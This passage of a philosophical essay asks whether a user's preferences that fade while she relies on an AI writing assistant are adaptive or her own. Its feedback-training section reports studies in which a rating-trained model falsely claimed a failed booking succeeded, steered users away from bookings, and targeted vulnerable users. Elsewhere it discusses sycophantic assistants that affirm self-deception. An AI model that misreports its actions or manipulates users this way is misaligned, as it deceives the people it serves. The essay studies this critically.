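Users can still change assistants, but doing so may become harder. Some assistants now remember earlier conversations, and *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that users who leave one lose that memory and have to teach another system their preferences from scratch. Switching would be easier if users could take their history with them. *The Memory Wars* (2025) goes further and compares switching to a "cognitive amputation". Ana may not know what she would be leaving behind, because ChatGPT mostly updates its memory without the user asking, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026).

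The claim that memory makes assistants hard to leave still rests mainly on argument. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The model had access to earlier conversations for a randomly chosen group of them. People noticed the difference, but it did not change how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model. The researchers did not ask anyone to switch assistants, so starting again could still be hard in practice. Even then, memory would explain little about Ana, because it would make it harder for her to move to another assistant but no harder to write alone, which is what she gave up.

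Some users also feel guilty about leaving. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) discusses users of the companion app Replika who feel that deleting or neglecting their account would mean abandoning someone. Guilt makes leaving unpleasant but not impossible, and it seems less likely in someone who uses an assistant for reports.

With friends, only the perceived set of options changes. In January, Ana might have asked a friend to read her drafts. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people discussed a personal problem with either an AI that affirmed their views or a neutral one. Those who talked to the affirming AI expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, although their friends were as available as before. In a separate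 three-week study, the same researchers found no effect on how much time people spent with others, so people apparently kept seeing their friends even if it seemed more of an effort.

This reply to the objection has a weakness. Almost everything takes some effort, and if the feasible set shrank whenever an option became harder, nearly any change of mind could count as adaptation. The reply is most convincing if Ana believes that no realistic amount of practice would let her write well alone.

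### Other explanations for the same change

Even if Ana's options have shrunk, something else may have changed her goals or raised her ratings. Most of the other possible causes could affect someone whose options had never narrowed.

| Explanation | What drives it | Does it need a restricted set? | Could Ana know of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Relief from wanting what seems out of reach | Yes, real or perceived | Probably not while it is happening |
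| Learning | Finding out what different ways of writing are like | No | Yes, and she could give her reasons |
| Habit and liking for the familiar | Repeated use | No | Yes, though she might mistake it for better drafts |
| Dependence | A growing urge to use the assistant, even if she enjoys it less | No | Often, for example during an outage |
| Persuasion by the assistant | A consistent slant in what it writes | No | Only if she notices the slant |
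| Raised standard of comparison | Seeing her own prose beside smoother prose | No, a new option causes it | Yes, for example by rereading her old drafts |

There is little to regret if Ana's preferences changed because she learned something, for example if she tried writing short, plain reports, found that colleagues acted on them, and stopped caring about combative essays. Kanwal and Tran cite research suggesting that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain, because people learn or infer from the choice what they like. An ideal adopted from a teacher could well be weak or uncertain. But these inferences can be wrong. If Ana has pasted in the assistant's paragraphs for months and concludes from this that she must value speed, she may be mistaking tiredness for a preference.

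Familiarity might explain Ana's ratings without any change in her goals. Kirk and colleagues made some versions of their model act like a friend and others keep their distance. People rated the distant versions about 0.19 points more engaging with each session, on a 100-point scale. Ana's rise from 4.8 to 6.3 is a quarter of her scale, so at that rate it would take about 130 sessions, or six months at one per weekday. Nobody knows whether ratings would keep rising at that rate for so long. If they did, familiarity alone could produce a rise like Ana's, but it would not explain why she now ranks her own voice last.

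Kirk and colleagues treat wanting something more while liking it less as a sign of dependence. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when their conversations ended, and found this pattern in 23% of participants, while liking and wanting rose together in another 45%. The friendlier versions of the assistant led to about one extra case of the first pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of the distant versions. Ana's rising ratings count against this kind of dependence, which should have lowered her enjoyment. We cannot tell from her ratings whether she changed her mind or gave up, but they help us assess some of the other explanations. She might still depend on the assistant in the ordinary sense of being unable to manage without it, but that would be a loss of skill.

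An assistant can persuade people without arguing for anything. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave 1,506 people a writing assistant that leaned toward one side of a debate. The assistant changed both what they wrote and what they later said they believed. A slant in style might work similarly. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the share of essays taking no side was about 69% higher among heavy users of a model than among people who had no access to one. Essays written with the model also had about half as many pronouns, as impersonal language replaced first-person argument. Ana's drafts would therefore become less personal and less combative every week, though her teacher admired both qualities. She might come to think that balanced, impersonal essays are better without ever having considered a reason.

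A raised standard of comparison reverses the fable. The fox is frustrated because the grapes are out of reach, whereas Ana can now easily get fluent paragraphs, and her own look worse beside them. Her prose in February may be no clumsier than it was a year before. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used the affirming AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). Part of the difference seemed to arise because the affirming AI came closer to making users feel as understood as other people did. For Ana, a raised standard may matter most as the beginning of an adaptation, because once she concludes from the comparison that she will never write well enough, she has a reason to stop wanting to.

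Some users may not need any of these explanations. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users found their essays less in their own voice but were about as satisfied with them as people who had written without a model. Writing one essay leaves little time for a long-held ambition to fade, so some people are apparently content from the start with a text that does not sound like them.

### Contented subjects and feedback training

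Elster held that adaptation is not manipulation, even when it suits people in power. He denied both that rulers deliberately produce their subjects' contentment and that this contentment exists because it benefits the rulers.

A benefit can explain the contentment that produces it only if some mechanism leads from the benefit back to the contentment. Contented subjects may please a ruler, but the ruler's pleasure doesn't make them more content. Training on user feedback can supply such a mechanism. Users rate a model's replies, developers adjust the model to produce more replies like those users approved of, and users then rate the adjusted model. After enough rounds, the model writes as it does because writing that way earned approval. This can happen without anyone intending to change what users want or noticing the change.

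Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested where such training could lead. They took a small model that almost always behaved acceptably and retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the model learned to say it had made the booking.

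The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The retrained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This is close to the fable because the user cannot have the trip and may end up wanting it less, but the doubts come from the model and not from the user's own frustration.

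In another scenario, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and behaved well with nearly everyone else. If something similar happened with real users, a study that averaged over all users could easily miss it.

It is hard to say whether the model intended any of this. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before replying, it often justified manipulating users as for their own good. But such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its replies. Developers who train on ratings may intend only that users be satisfied. Feedback training therefore differs from both cases Elster considered. The effect on the user explains the behaviour, as in manipulation, but nobody need have planned it, as with Elster's rulers. Developers also have less and less excuse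 for not knowing the risk, since *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) had already named training on human feedback as a possible source of manipulation.

These were simulated users, and the evidence from released models is less direct. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that their tendency to seek a relationship with the user rose by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. They suggest the rise may come from training on ratings of single interactions, because friendly models are most appealing at first. The trend fits their explanation, but developers might also have made their models friendlier on purpose.

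There is also reason to doubt that training has selected for a change like Ana's, because a thumbs-up rewards a model for a reply or a conversation, not for the fading of a user's ambition over six months. It may well reward the finished paragraph that lets Ana go to bed. That paragraph satisfies her desire at the time but not her second-order desire to struggle with her own sentences. Knox and colleagues compare this kind of design to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. The fading of Ana's ambition would then be a side effect of replies that training did select for. If developers instead rewarded models for months of continued use, training might select for the fading itself, because users who no longer want to write alone are likely to come back more often.

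Ana's frustration contributes to this selection. She approves of the paragraph because it brings relief, and her approval makes similar paragraphs more likely. Her relief explains why her wants adapt, as Elster thought, and helps explain why the assistant keeps offering what she adapts to.

### How much of the account carries over

Elster's mechanism fits the version of Ana who gave up. His idea of a feasible set also fits, if it covers what she believes she can do and how well and how soon she could do it. A user's freedom to close the chat window is then good evidence against adaptation only if she knows she could manage without the assistant. A novelist who uses one for emails but writes her books alone probably knows this. Someone who hasn't written a page unaided since the winter may not, and she could overestimate or underestimate her ability.

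The claim that adaptation comes from within the person needs more revision. Ana's frustration is her own, but developers may have trained the assistant on the approval of many users who felt the same relief. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a related danger, in which an AI system pursues a person's stated goal while gradually reducing their ability to revise it. The assistant may be giving Ana the speed and polish she asks for every week, but if she decides in the autumn that she wants her own voice after all, she may find it harder to recover than it would have been in January.

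## The view that how a preference was formed decides

Ana never decided to lose her ambition, but people choose few of their wants. Hardly anyone chooses to love the songs of their childhood, for example. Elster did not explain why the drive behind adaptation should make a want less a person's own when many other unchosen causes do not.

One way to fill the gap is to specify which causes undermine a preference. A preference is then the person's own only if it was formed in the right way, however content she is with it now. It is hard to say what the right way is.

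### Influences that have to stay hidden

Colburn defines autonomy as "deciding for oneself what is valuable" and then living by that decision. He broadly follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Colburn's argument about adaptation concerns only the deciding, because living by the decision is a matter of success in pursuing one's aims.

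To decide for herself, a person must endorse what she pursues, meaning that she judges it valuable or would if she reflected. Colburn imagines a gifted geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without ever consciously weighing it against a concert career. She meets this condition because she knew the alternatives and could have explained her choice if asked. A person's reflection must also be independent, though not free of all influence, since nobody's is. Gerald Dworkin, who had proposed a similar requirement, gave hypnosis, coercive persuasion and subliminal messages as examples of influences that violate it, but he conceded that he had no general account of what distinguishes them from influences that don't.

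Colburn proposes that such influences are covert. An influence is covert if it could not explain the preference once the person knew about it. In an example he borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film. In the interval people want ice cream, and they think this is because ice cream is good. An observer who knows about the frames gives a different explanation, in which the audience's opinion of ice cream plays no part. (Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, notes that the marketing researcher behind this story later admitted to faking his evidence, but the example works just as well as fiction.)

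Usually the two explanations agree. If a man says he practises the harp because playing it well is valuable, other people will explain his practice by saying that he believes this. When a person's own account drops out of the true explanation altogether, Colburn says, she has not decided for herself. His argument against adaptation then has four steps:

1. A preference is autonomous only if the person has decided for herself what is valuable.
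2. She has not decided for herself if a covert influence explains the preference.
3. Adaptation is always a covert influence.
4. So adaptive preferences are not autonomous.

The fox illustrates the third step. He says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, but he could not keep saying so if he knew that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. Elster's character planner knows what she is doing and why, though her methods may be covert. She might, for example, ask an expert in hidden persuasion to change her wants. But she is aware of her decision to ask, and Colburn thinks that is what matters.

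The first Ana passes this test. She says she dropped the ideal because it was her teacher's and did not suit the reports she writes, and an observer would give the same explanation. Her January ambition looks more doubtful, because she had absorbed it without noticing and lost it when she examined it. But she may have lost it only because she asked herself for the first time whether she wanted to write like that, and not because she learned where the wish came from.

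On the third step's terms, whether the Ana who gave up has adapted depends on how she lost her wish to write combative essays. Suppose that by June she thinks such essays are childish, and that she would drop this opinion if she saw that she had formed it only after failing to write them. She is then like the fox. But her wish may also have faded without any such opinion to replace it. She could then say accurately, "It felt hopeless, so I stopped caring", and still not care. Her frustration would explain the change just as well after she knew about it, so it would not be covert, and she would not have adapted.

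Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, reports a referee's similar point that people can alter their preferences in light of their options without any covert influence. Bruckner suggests a charitable reading, on which covert influence explains what is wrong with only some of these preferences. That rescues the argument, but the verdict on Ana now depends on whether she told herself a story about essays, which seems a minor basis for it.

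### Whether she would have resisted

John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, asks instead what the person would have thought of how the preference formed. He grants that nobody is self-made and looks for a way to tell which influences leave our values our own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Second, this lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

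By 1993 he had added that the person must also be minimally rational about the desire now, with no obvious conflicts among her desires that significantly affect what she does. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, he also said that his focus on desires had been too narrow and that he hoped the conditions would cover values and character traits. This broader scope helps with Ana's case, since she lost an ideal as much as a desire.

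Quante (2012), in *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy*, describes the view as a development of theories like Frankfurt's that also considers a person's history. Christman thought this was necessary because someone could condition a person so thoroughly that all her desires cohered for the rest of her life. If we looked only at coherence, we would find nothing wrong. The requirement that nothing inhibit self-reflection has a similar purpose. Without it, a brainwasher could meet the first condition by making his victims welcome the brainwashing.

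The Ana who changed her mind attended to the change in March and welcomed it. For the Ana who gave up, the result depends on when we imagine her attending to it. In February she was still annoyed with herself for reaching for the easy version, so she would probably have resisted the change if she had seen it coming. By May the wish had mostly gone, and she might not have minded. The conditions do not specify a time, but the earlier one seems the better choice, because indifference in May may only show how far the process had gone. Judged as of February, she fails the test, whether or not she ever formed an opinion about combative essays.

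The two tests therefore come apart, and they do so in both directions.

| Case | Does a covert influence explain the preference? | Did the person resist, or would they have? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana thinks it over in March and drops the ideal | No | No |
| Ana gives up and tells herself that such essays are childish | Yes | Probably, in February |
| Ana sees her wish fading, fights to keep it, and loses it anyway | No | Yes |
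| A filmgoer wants ice cream because of hidden frames, and would gladly have agreed to them | Yes | No |

A "yes" in either column counts against the preference. The filmgoer passes the second test because Christman lets people's own attitudes determine which processes are acceptable. He says that for any process someone calls destructive of autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants their choices formed that way.

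The Ana who fights and loses is perhaps the more realistic of the two, since people do watch themselves become lazy about things they care for. She knows exactly what is happening to her, so nothing about it is covert, yet it would be strange to say that she decided for herself to stop caring. Colburn could reply that he called the absence of covert influence necessary for independence but left open whether it was sufficient. He could also say that she fails his other condition as long as she still judges her own voice to be worth more than speed. But this judgement may fade along with the wish, and then he has no grounds left for objecting. The resistance test gives a better result in this case.

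Colburn objects that a list of conditions does not explain why they matter, for example why it should be important that a person would not have resisted. He thinks history matters only because it affects how well people understand their own wants. We give weight to a person's view of what makes her life go well, and we have less reason to do so when the reasons she gives are not the real ones. This explains well what is wrong with the fox, but not what is wrong when someone understands perfectly well why she stopped caring and wishes she hadn't.

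### Ana learns how it happened and keeps her taste

Suppose that in July someone shows the Ana who gave up exactly how her ranking came to change. She accepts the whole account and still ranks speed first.

Colburn says that when people learn that a hidden influence produced one of their preferences, one of three things must happen. They may lose the preference. They may disown it but be unable to shake it off, in which case it has become a craving. Or they may keep it because they can give other reasons for it, in which case we have to revise our view of what explains it. Ana keeps hers and can give reasons for it, since her colleagues do need their reports on time. In one passage, Colburn goes further and says that a preference's persistence may show that the hidden influence was never the right explanation.

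That seems wrong about Ana. She would not have reached her June ranking without what happened in February and April. The trouble, as Bruckner says, is that Colburn ignores the difference between what causes a person to form a preference and what causes them to keep it. Ana may have come to put speed first because she gave up, and may still do so because of her colleagues' deadlines.

*Beyond History* argues that a preference must develop autonomously and that the person must also maintain it autonomously, so good reasons for keeping a preference cannot make up for a bad beginning. By that standard, Ana's preference still fails in July, and will fail however carefully she thinks, because she cannot change what happened in the spring. This standard is harsh, but a defender of the historical view could say instead that she formed the preference again in July, by a process she could see and did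 not resist. The reply is reasonable, though it means that reflection alone can make a want with a bad history the person's own.

But her reflection might itself be a product of what happened in the spring. The philosopher Robert Young proposed that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning how socialisation produced it. Christman objected that severe enough conditioning could make her identify with the desire even then. Nobody has conditioned Ana severely, but if she still falsely believes that she could never write well alone, hearing how she was discouraged has not corrected that belief. We would have more reason to trust her answer in July if she had first spent a few weeks finding out how well she could write alone.

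### Tastes nobody noticed forming

Many harmless tastes form without people noticing. People who grew up with rye bread or brass bands often love them all their lives, and few could say when they started to. If an unnoticed cause makes a preference less a person's own, then most of what people like is not really theirs.

Colburn answers that a cause can be unnoticed without being covert. Hearing Handel makes him want to hear more Handel, partly through sound waves and nerves he knows nothing about. He might wake up wanting to climb Ben Nevis because of a photograph he has forgotten. If someone reminded him of the photograph, he could still want to climb the mountain, and the photograph would still explain how the wish began. Similarly, people can know that they love rye bread because their parents served it, and still love it.

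This answer works for tastes, but less well for convictions. A man might believe that his country's music is the best in the world, but would lose that belief if he realised that he would have said the same of any other country's music had he grown up there. His upbringing explains his belief only as long as he doesn't see that it does, so the influence is covert and his preference is not autonomous. Many religious and moral commitments may be like this. A defender can accept this result and say that such commitments become people's own when they survive the discovery, as many do. Fewer commitments then count as non-autonomous than the objection implies, though many still do.

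Childhood raises a different problem for the test of whether someone resisted the process. Some children fight piano lessons and grow up to love the piano. They attended to the process and resisted it, so on a literal reading of the conditions, their love of the piano is not autonomous. A six-year-old's protests are surely not the minimally rational reflection the conditions require, but excluding them means we must judge the quality of someone's resistance before we can count it. We would have to make the same judgment about an adult who resists every new tool out of habit.

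The distinction between unnoticed and covert influence matters a good deal for users of assistants. Ana may have come to like smooth, balanced prose because she read hundreds of drafts written that way. If she learns this and still likes such prose, her taste is no worse than a taste for Handel. Crisp's example of a cosmetic called Pongo Peach, which Colburn also discusses, is a worse case. Customers think they buy it to look good, but advertising has linked it to an unconscious desire for adventure. An advertisement that openly told adventurous people to buy the cosmetic would be ridiculous and would not work. An assistant's style would resemble Pongo Peach only if Ana liked it for a reason that would seem just as ridiculous to her once stated openly.

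Tore Sandven (1999) makes a broader criticism in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*. He denies that autonomy fundamentally conflicts with adjusting one's desires to what one can achieve. He attributes Elster's belief in such a conflict to a defective conception of human experience and rationality, and he finds the same defects in rational choice theory generally, which models people as choosing whatever best satisfies their preferences.

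Elster can answer part of this, since he never objected to people deliberately adjusting their desires. The criticism succeeds against him only if unchosen adjustment can be autonomous too. That is somewhat plausible, because people find out what they can do by trying, and it would be odd if the results didn't affect what they want. If Ana learned from her attempts in February that a strong personal style would take her ten years, letting the wish fade may be as sensible as deciding to drop it. But if she merely compared her paragraphs with the assistant's and concluded that she had no talent, she had poor grounds for giving it up.

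Neither test directly checks whether she was right. Christman leaves this out on purpose. He requires only that a person's beliefs contain no manifest inconsistency, and he argues that a stricter, external standard of rationality would separate autonomy from the decisions and judgements of real people. This protects people from experts who think they know better. However, someone who has given up because of a consistent but mistaken view of her own ability would also pass.

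### Two people with the same reasons

Bea, another invented user, also ranked her own voice first in January and speed first in June. By September, she and the Ana who changed her mind give identical reasons: they mostly write reports, and their colleagues want them clear and on time. Ana reached her ranking through these reasons, while Bea gave up and found them afterwards. It may seem unfair to call Ana's preference her own but not Bea's when nothing they now say distinguishes them.

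Ana and Bea might still act differently if their colleagues said they would enjoy something more personal and that deadlines no longer mattered. Ana would have reason to reconsider. If Bea is avoiding the blank page, she will look for another reason to leave the writing to the assistant. In that case her stated reasons do not explain her ranking, and Colburn can object to her preference because of what is true of her now.

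But perhaps Bea's reasons really do sustain her preference now, and she would respond to the announcement just as Ana would. On his view, nothing is then left to criticise. He suggests that the right history matters only as a means, and that insisting on it for its own sake makes a fetish of it. The resistance test would still give different results for the two women, because Bea would have resisted the change in February. The main support for that test is the case of a person whose whole life someone else has conditioned into harmony. That case is persuasive largely because someone else is directing the person's life, and nobody directed Bea's.

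Philosophers similarly disagree about whether people's histories affect their moral responsibility. *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016) sets out a theory on which they do, although its author had earlier defended the opposite position and remains officially agnostic. For Bea, at least, the case for looking at the past is strongest while we are unsure whether her reasons now explain her ranking, because her history is evidence about that even if it doesn't matter in itself.

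### Knowledge that spoils a good preference

Both views give weight to what people would think if they knew how their preferences arose. But people also abandon good preferences when they examine them. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) suggest that people often weigh information sensibly without knowing how they do it. When they analyse their reasons, they may focus on features that sound like plausible causes of their liking, such as the colours in a painting, and overlook others that had mattered more to them. Their preferences then change, sometimes for the worse. If someone had asked Ana in January why she liked her own rough paragraphs, she might have found no respectable answer and concluded that she didn't like them.

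A partial reply is that these people are guessing at their reasons, whereas the test for covert influence supposes that the person learns the true cause. But learning the true cause can also do harm. Someone who learns that she took up running to impress a former boyfriend may be embarrassed enough to stop, even if running had been good for her and she had come to enjoy it.

Bruckner argues that covert influence does not show that anything is wrong with a preference, and he suspects that Colburn confuses causes with justifications. The hidden frames caused the audience to want ice cream without giving them a reason to want it, but the audience may have had other reasons, such as a hot evening or excellent ice cream. Colburn can answer that he is concerned with who made the decision, not with whether the ice cream was worth wanting. People can be led to something good without having decided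 on it themselves.

That answer protects the theory but makes it less useful in practice. A preference that lapses when the person learns its cause was not necessarily a bad one for her to have. The lapse also does not prove that the influence was covert. The definition requires that the cause *could not* have explained the preference once she knew of it, and a single reaction shows only that it did not on this occasion. If Ana drops speed to third after an interviewer tells her how she came to rank it first, she may have recognised her ranking as a rationalisation, or she may just be embarrassed at having given up.

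## The view that the person's own endorsement decides

*Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010) describes Amy, a tennis player whose parents forced her into relentless practice as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. She is now free of them and still loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, so Breakey concludes that we may have to respect a preference however it came about. Some philosophers go further and hold that a preference is fully a person's own if she now endorses it on reflection. If they are right, all that matters is whether Ana endorses her June ranking, even though she stopped trying in February.

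### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt set out his account of second-order desires in a 1971 essay, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). He distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move one to act, which he calls a second-order volition. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, without wanting it to move him to take the drug. Frankfurt thinks that people identify with some of their desires and withdraw from others by forming second-order volitions, and that merely wanting to have a desire is not enough.

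Frankfurt's main illustration is three addicts who have the same irresistible craving and always give in to it. One hates the craving and fights it every time. He has sided with his desire to abstain, so he can sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers which of his desires he wants to act on and doesn't care which one prevails. The third is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt says that this man's will is not free, because the craving would have moved him whether or not he wanted it to, but that he still takes the drug of his own free will.

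Ana's pull toward the assistant is much weaker than an addiction, but she can relate to it in any of these ways. When she pasted in a paragraph in January and was annoyed with herself, she resembled the addict who fights the addiction. If by June she is glad to be someone who cares about speed, she resembles the contented addict, and Frankfurt would count the preference as hers. He would do so whether she had given up or changed her mind, and even if she had never deliberated about it. Frankfurt points out that some people who want to be kind are kind naturally, without forethought or effort.

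Frankfurt also allows that a person might have the will she wants by chance or because of forces beyond her control. Even if somebody else deliberately made the contented addict an addict, Frankfurt thinks that both that person and the addict may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. But this answers a question about responsibility. Nobody wants to blame Ana for handing in polished reports, and people can be responsible for acting on wants they would have been better off not acquiring.

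Watson objects that second-order desires are only further desires. A person could be as indifferent to them as the wanton is to his ordinary ones, so it is unclear why they should have any special authority. Adding a third level raises the same question about that level. Frankfurt had already argued that the series can end without being arbitrary. If someone wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, and he can properly refuse to discuss whether he wants to want to want it. Watson thinks this uses identification to explain the levels of desire, when the levels were supposed to explain identification. He prefers to start from what a person judges to be good, which may differ from what she most strongly wants.

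### Whether the new want fits the person's reasons

The test of coherence that Bovens proposed in *Sour grapes and character planning* also looks at the wants a person has now. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, explains it through the fable. The fox has stopped wanting the grapes that he can't reach, but he remains the kind of fox who likes juicy summer fruits. His position is roughly this:

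1. He likes juicy summer fruits.
2. These grapes are juicy summer fruits.
3. He does not want these grapes.

This is not a strict contradiction, since a fox who has just eaten could accept all three. But the starving fox has no such reason to turn down the grapes. All that sets them apart is that they are out of reach, which doesn't affect how good they would be to eat. Bovens says that the fox wants them in one respect and doesn't in another. A fox who had planned his character would also have changed his general liking for juicy fruits, and his wants would fit together again.

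Bovens therefore disagrees with Elster about what is wrong with sour grapes. He thinks the problem is that the fox's wants fit together poorly, not that the fox lacks autonomy. In his view, a preference can be fully rational even if the person did not acquire it autonomously.

Suppose that Ana, who ranks her own voice fourth in June, still admires certain essayists because they sound like nobody else. This resembles the fox's position, but admiration alone proves little, since many people admire violinists without wanting to play the violin. If Ana has changed her mind, she can also explain why she admires a distinctive voice in others but ranks her own fourth. She mostly writes reports, and she thinks that what she loves in an essay would be out of place in a report.

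The clash is clearer if she admires a voice in the kind of writing she does herself. Perhaps she tells a colleague that his reports are the best in the office because you can hear him thinking, but can't say why this wouldn't be just as good in hers. She may answer that she would never manage it. That explains why she stopped trying, but not why she would value it so little if she could.

Whether Ana is inconsistent depends on how we describe what she admires. If she admires good writing in general, the same standard covers her essayists and her reports, and even the Ana who changed her mind looks inconsistent. If she admires good essays in particular, there may be no inconsistency. But the fox could defend himself in the same way, by saying that he has only ever liked juicy fruits that hang low. We have to find out which description matches the person's own reasons, perhaps from what she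 praises when she isn't thinking about her own work.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) identifies a similar error in how people weigh their reasons. Someone with a long commute is choosing a car and cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior. If he can no longer buy the efficient car, he may sensibly buy the elegant one. But his commute is as long as before, so he has no reason to start caring more about interiors. Likewise, if Ana's own voice really was out of reach, she had a good reason to stop working on it, but no reason to think that a voice matters less in writing. Her ranking doesn't distinguish these two changes, because she may be ranking what she is working toward or what she thinks good writing needs.

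### Why adapting can be sensible

Much adaptation is harmless or even beneficial. Many children wish they could fly, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, otherwise a critic of adaptive preferences, thinks we are better off for having accepted that we can't. In 2009, Bruckner defended adaptive preferences by arguing that one is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it, a test that Breakey quotes. Elster had focused on whether people acquire their preferences autonomously, but for Bruckner it is enough that they could autonomously retain them, by identifying with the preferences and with their reasons for them. A preference that passes the test gives the person a reason to act, though other reasons may outweigh it. Because the test depends on what the person would endorse, it also covers the many preferences that people never examine.

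Breakey adds that critics have confused several different changes. A person may decide that a desire is immoral and resist it. She may resign herself and stop acting on a desire she still has. She may persuade herself, like the fox in the fable, that nobody would enjoy the grapes. Or she may work up a distaste that hides the desire and disappears as soon as the thing becomes available. Breakey defends a different change, which he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. In this case, someone loses a desire because having it made her unhappy and she was unlikely to satisfy it. The process can be largely unconscious, as long as she is aware at some level that she is not succeeding, is dissatisfied with this, and has no reason to expect improvement.

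Breakey argues against Elster that deliberately shaping one's own desires is a matter of degree. People who burn their old photographs or tell themselves to grow up are choosing their ends to some extent, though far less than someone who trains as a Stoic. He also argues against Sen and Nussbaum that many of their examples do not involve changed preferences at all. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have thought abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Breakey says that Vasanti hates the abuse and is resigned to it but has not come to prefer it, and that reformers can challenge the beliefs behind her resignation without dismissing anything she wants.

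The Ana who gave up may not meet Breakey's conditions. She was failing in February and unhappy about it, but she may have had good reason to expect that practice would help. Breakey expects people to endorse adaptation that is accurate and informed, but not adaptation that rests on a mistake. This is plausible for people who discover the mistake. But however sincerely Ana reflected, she could not learn by reflection alone that another ten weeks of practice would have been enough.

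Bruckner thinks it would clearly be too demanding to require that she have all the relevant facts before her endorsement counts. He also thinks that not just any reflection is enough, since someone could reflect and still endorse preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. He admits that he has not worked out a standard between these extremes. This is a serious omission in Ana's case, because the two extremes could lead to opposite verdicts on her.

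One of Breakey's own arguments also counts against Ana's adaptation. He quotes the Stoic Epictetus, who warned that anyone who can give or withhold what you want is your master. Fulfilling Ana's earlier wish for a voice of her own depended mostly on her effort. The speed and polish she now wants depend on a company that can change or withdraw the assistant, so by adapting she has given up some of the control over her life that the Stoics hoped to gain.

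Breakey also argues that an endorsed preference gives other people a reason to respect what someone chooses for herself, but not to distribute opportunities to others as if they shared her circumstances. If Ana endorses her ranking, that is a good reason to give her fast, polished drafts, but a poor reason to train an assistant to write that way for people who still want to find a voice. This could happen if developers train the assistant on her ratings.

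### When the standards adapt too

Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman about a woman who was brought up to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. If endorsement decides, she should side with her wish to be obedient. Friedman thinks the woman might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance and tried to revise her wish to be obedient.

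Watson has a similar worry about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to like their place in it. These citizens may well be moved by exactly the desires they want to be moved by. Watson concedes that his own theory has this problem too, presumably because conditioning can also shape what people judge to be good.

Nobody has conditioned Ana, but by June the assistant's drafts may have persuaded her that good prose never draws attention to its writer. When she checks her ranking against this standard, the two agree. But if the same months with the assistant changed both, the standard is not an independent check on the ranking.

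The likelihood ratio used for Ana's ratings also applies to her endorsement. Suppose 90% of users who changed their minds would endorse their new ranking, compared with 30% of those who gave up. Ana's endorsement would then triple the odds that she changed her mind rather than gave up. But if the standards of those who gave up have also adapted, so that 90% of them would endorse their ranking too, her endorsement would not change the odds.

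Ana might also reflect by talking to the assistant. Leuenberger (2026), in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, sees some benefits in such conversations, at least with AI companions, which people use as friends or romantic partners. Talking to a companion can prompt introspection much as a diary does, and people may tell it things they would be embarrassed to tell a person. This can help them notice that they are being inconsistent or deceiving themselves. But companions tend to be agreeable, and they have access only to what users choose to share, since they cannot watch what a user does or talk to someone else about it. Leuenberger therefore thinks they are poorly suited to correcting self-deception and may even encourage it.

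Her argument rests on how companions are designed, not on an experiment. A writing assistant may be better placed in one respect. If it keeps a record of Ana's drafts and earlier goals, it has evidence she might not think to mention, such as the paragraphs she tried to write alone in February. But it might not bring this up, because some assistants are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users and affirming them whether or not this is warranted. Suppose Ana says she has finally outgrown her obsession with having a voice and asks if this is healthy. A sycophantic assistant would probably agree, and might add that clear prose is considerate to busy colleagues. If she had asked on a worse day whether she was abandoning something she loved, it might have agreed with that instead. In both cases, it would give her better arguments for what she already suspected.

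The effect could extend beyond one verdict. *Who Am I When You're a Bot? (2026)*, the article Leuenberger's post is based on, describes self-conceptions as a framework people use to interpret the world and plan their lives. If months of agreeable conversation lead Ana to think of herself as a practical person who was never really a writer, she will judge her goals by what suits a practical person.

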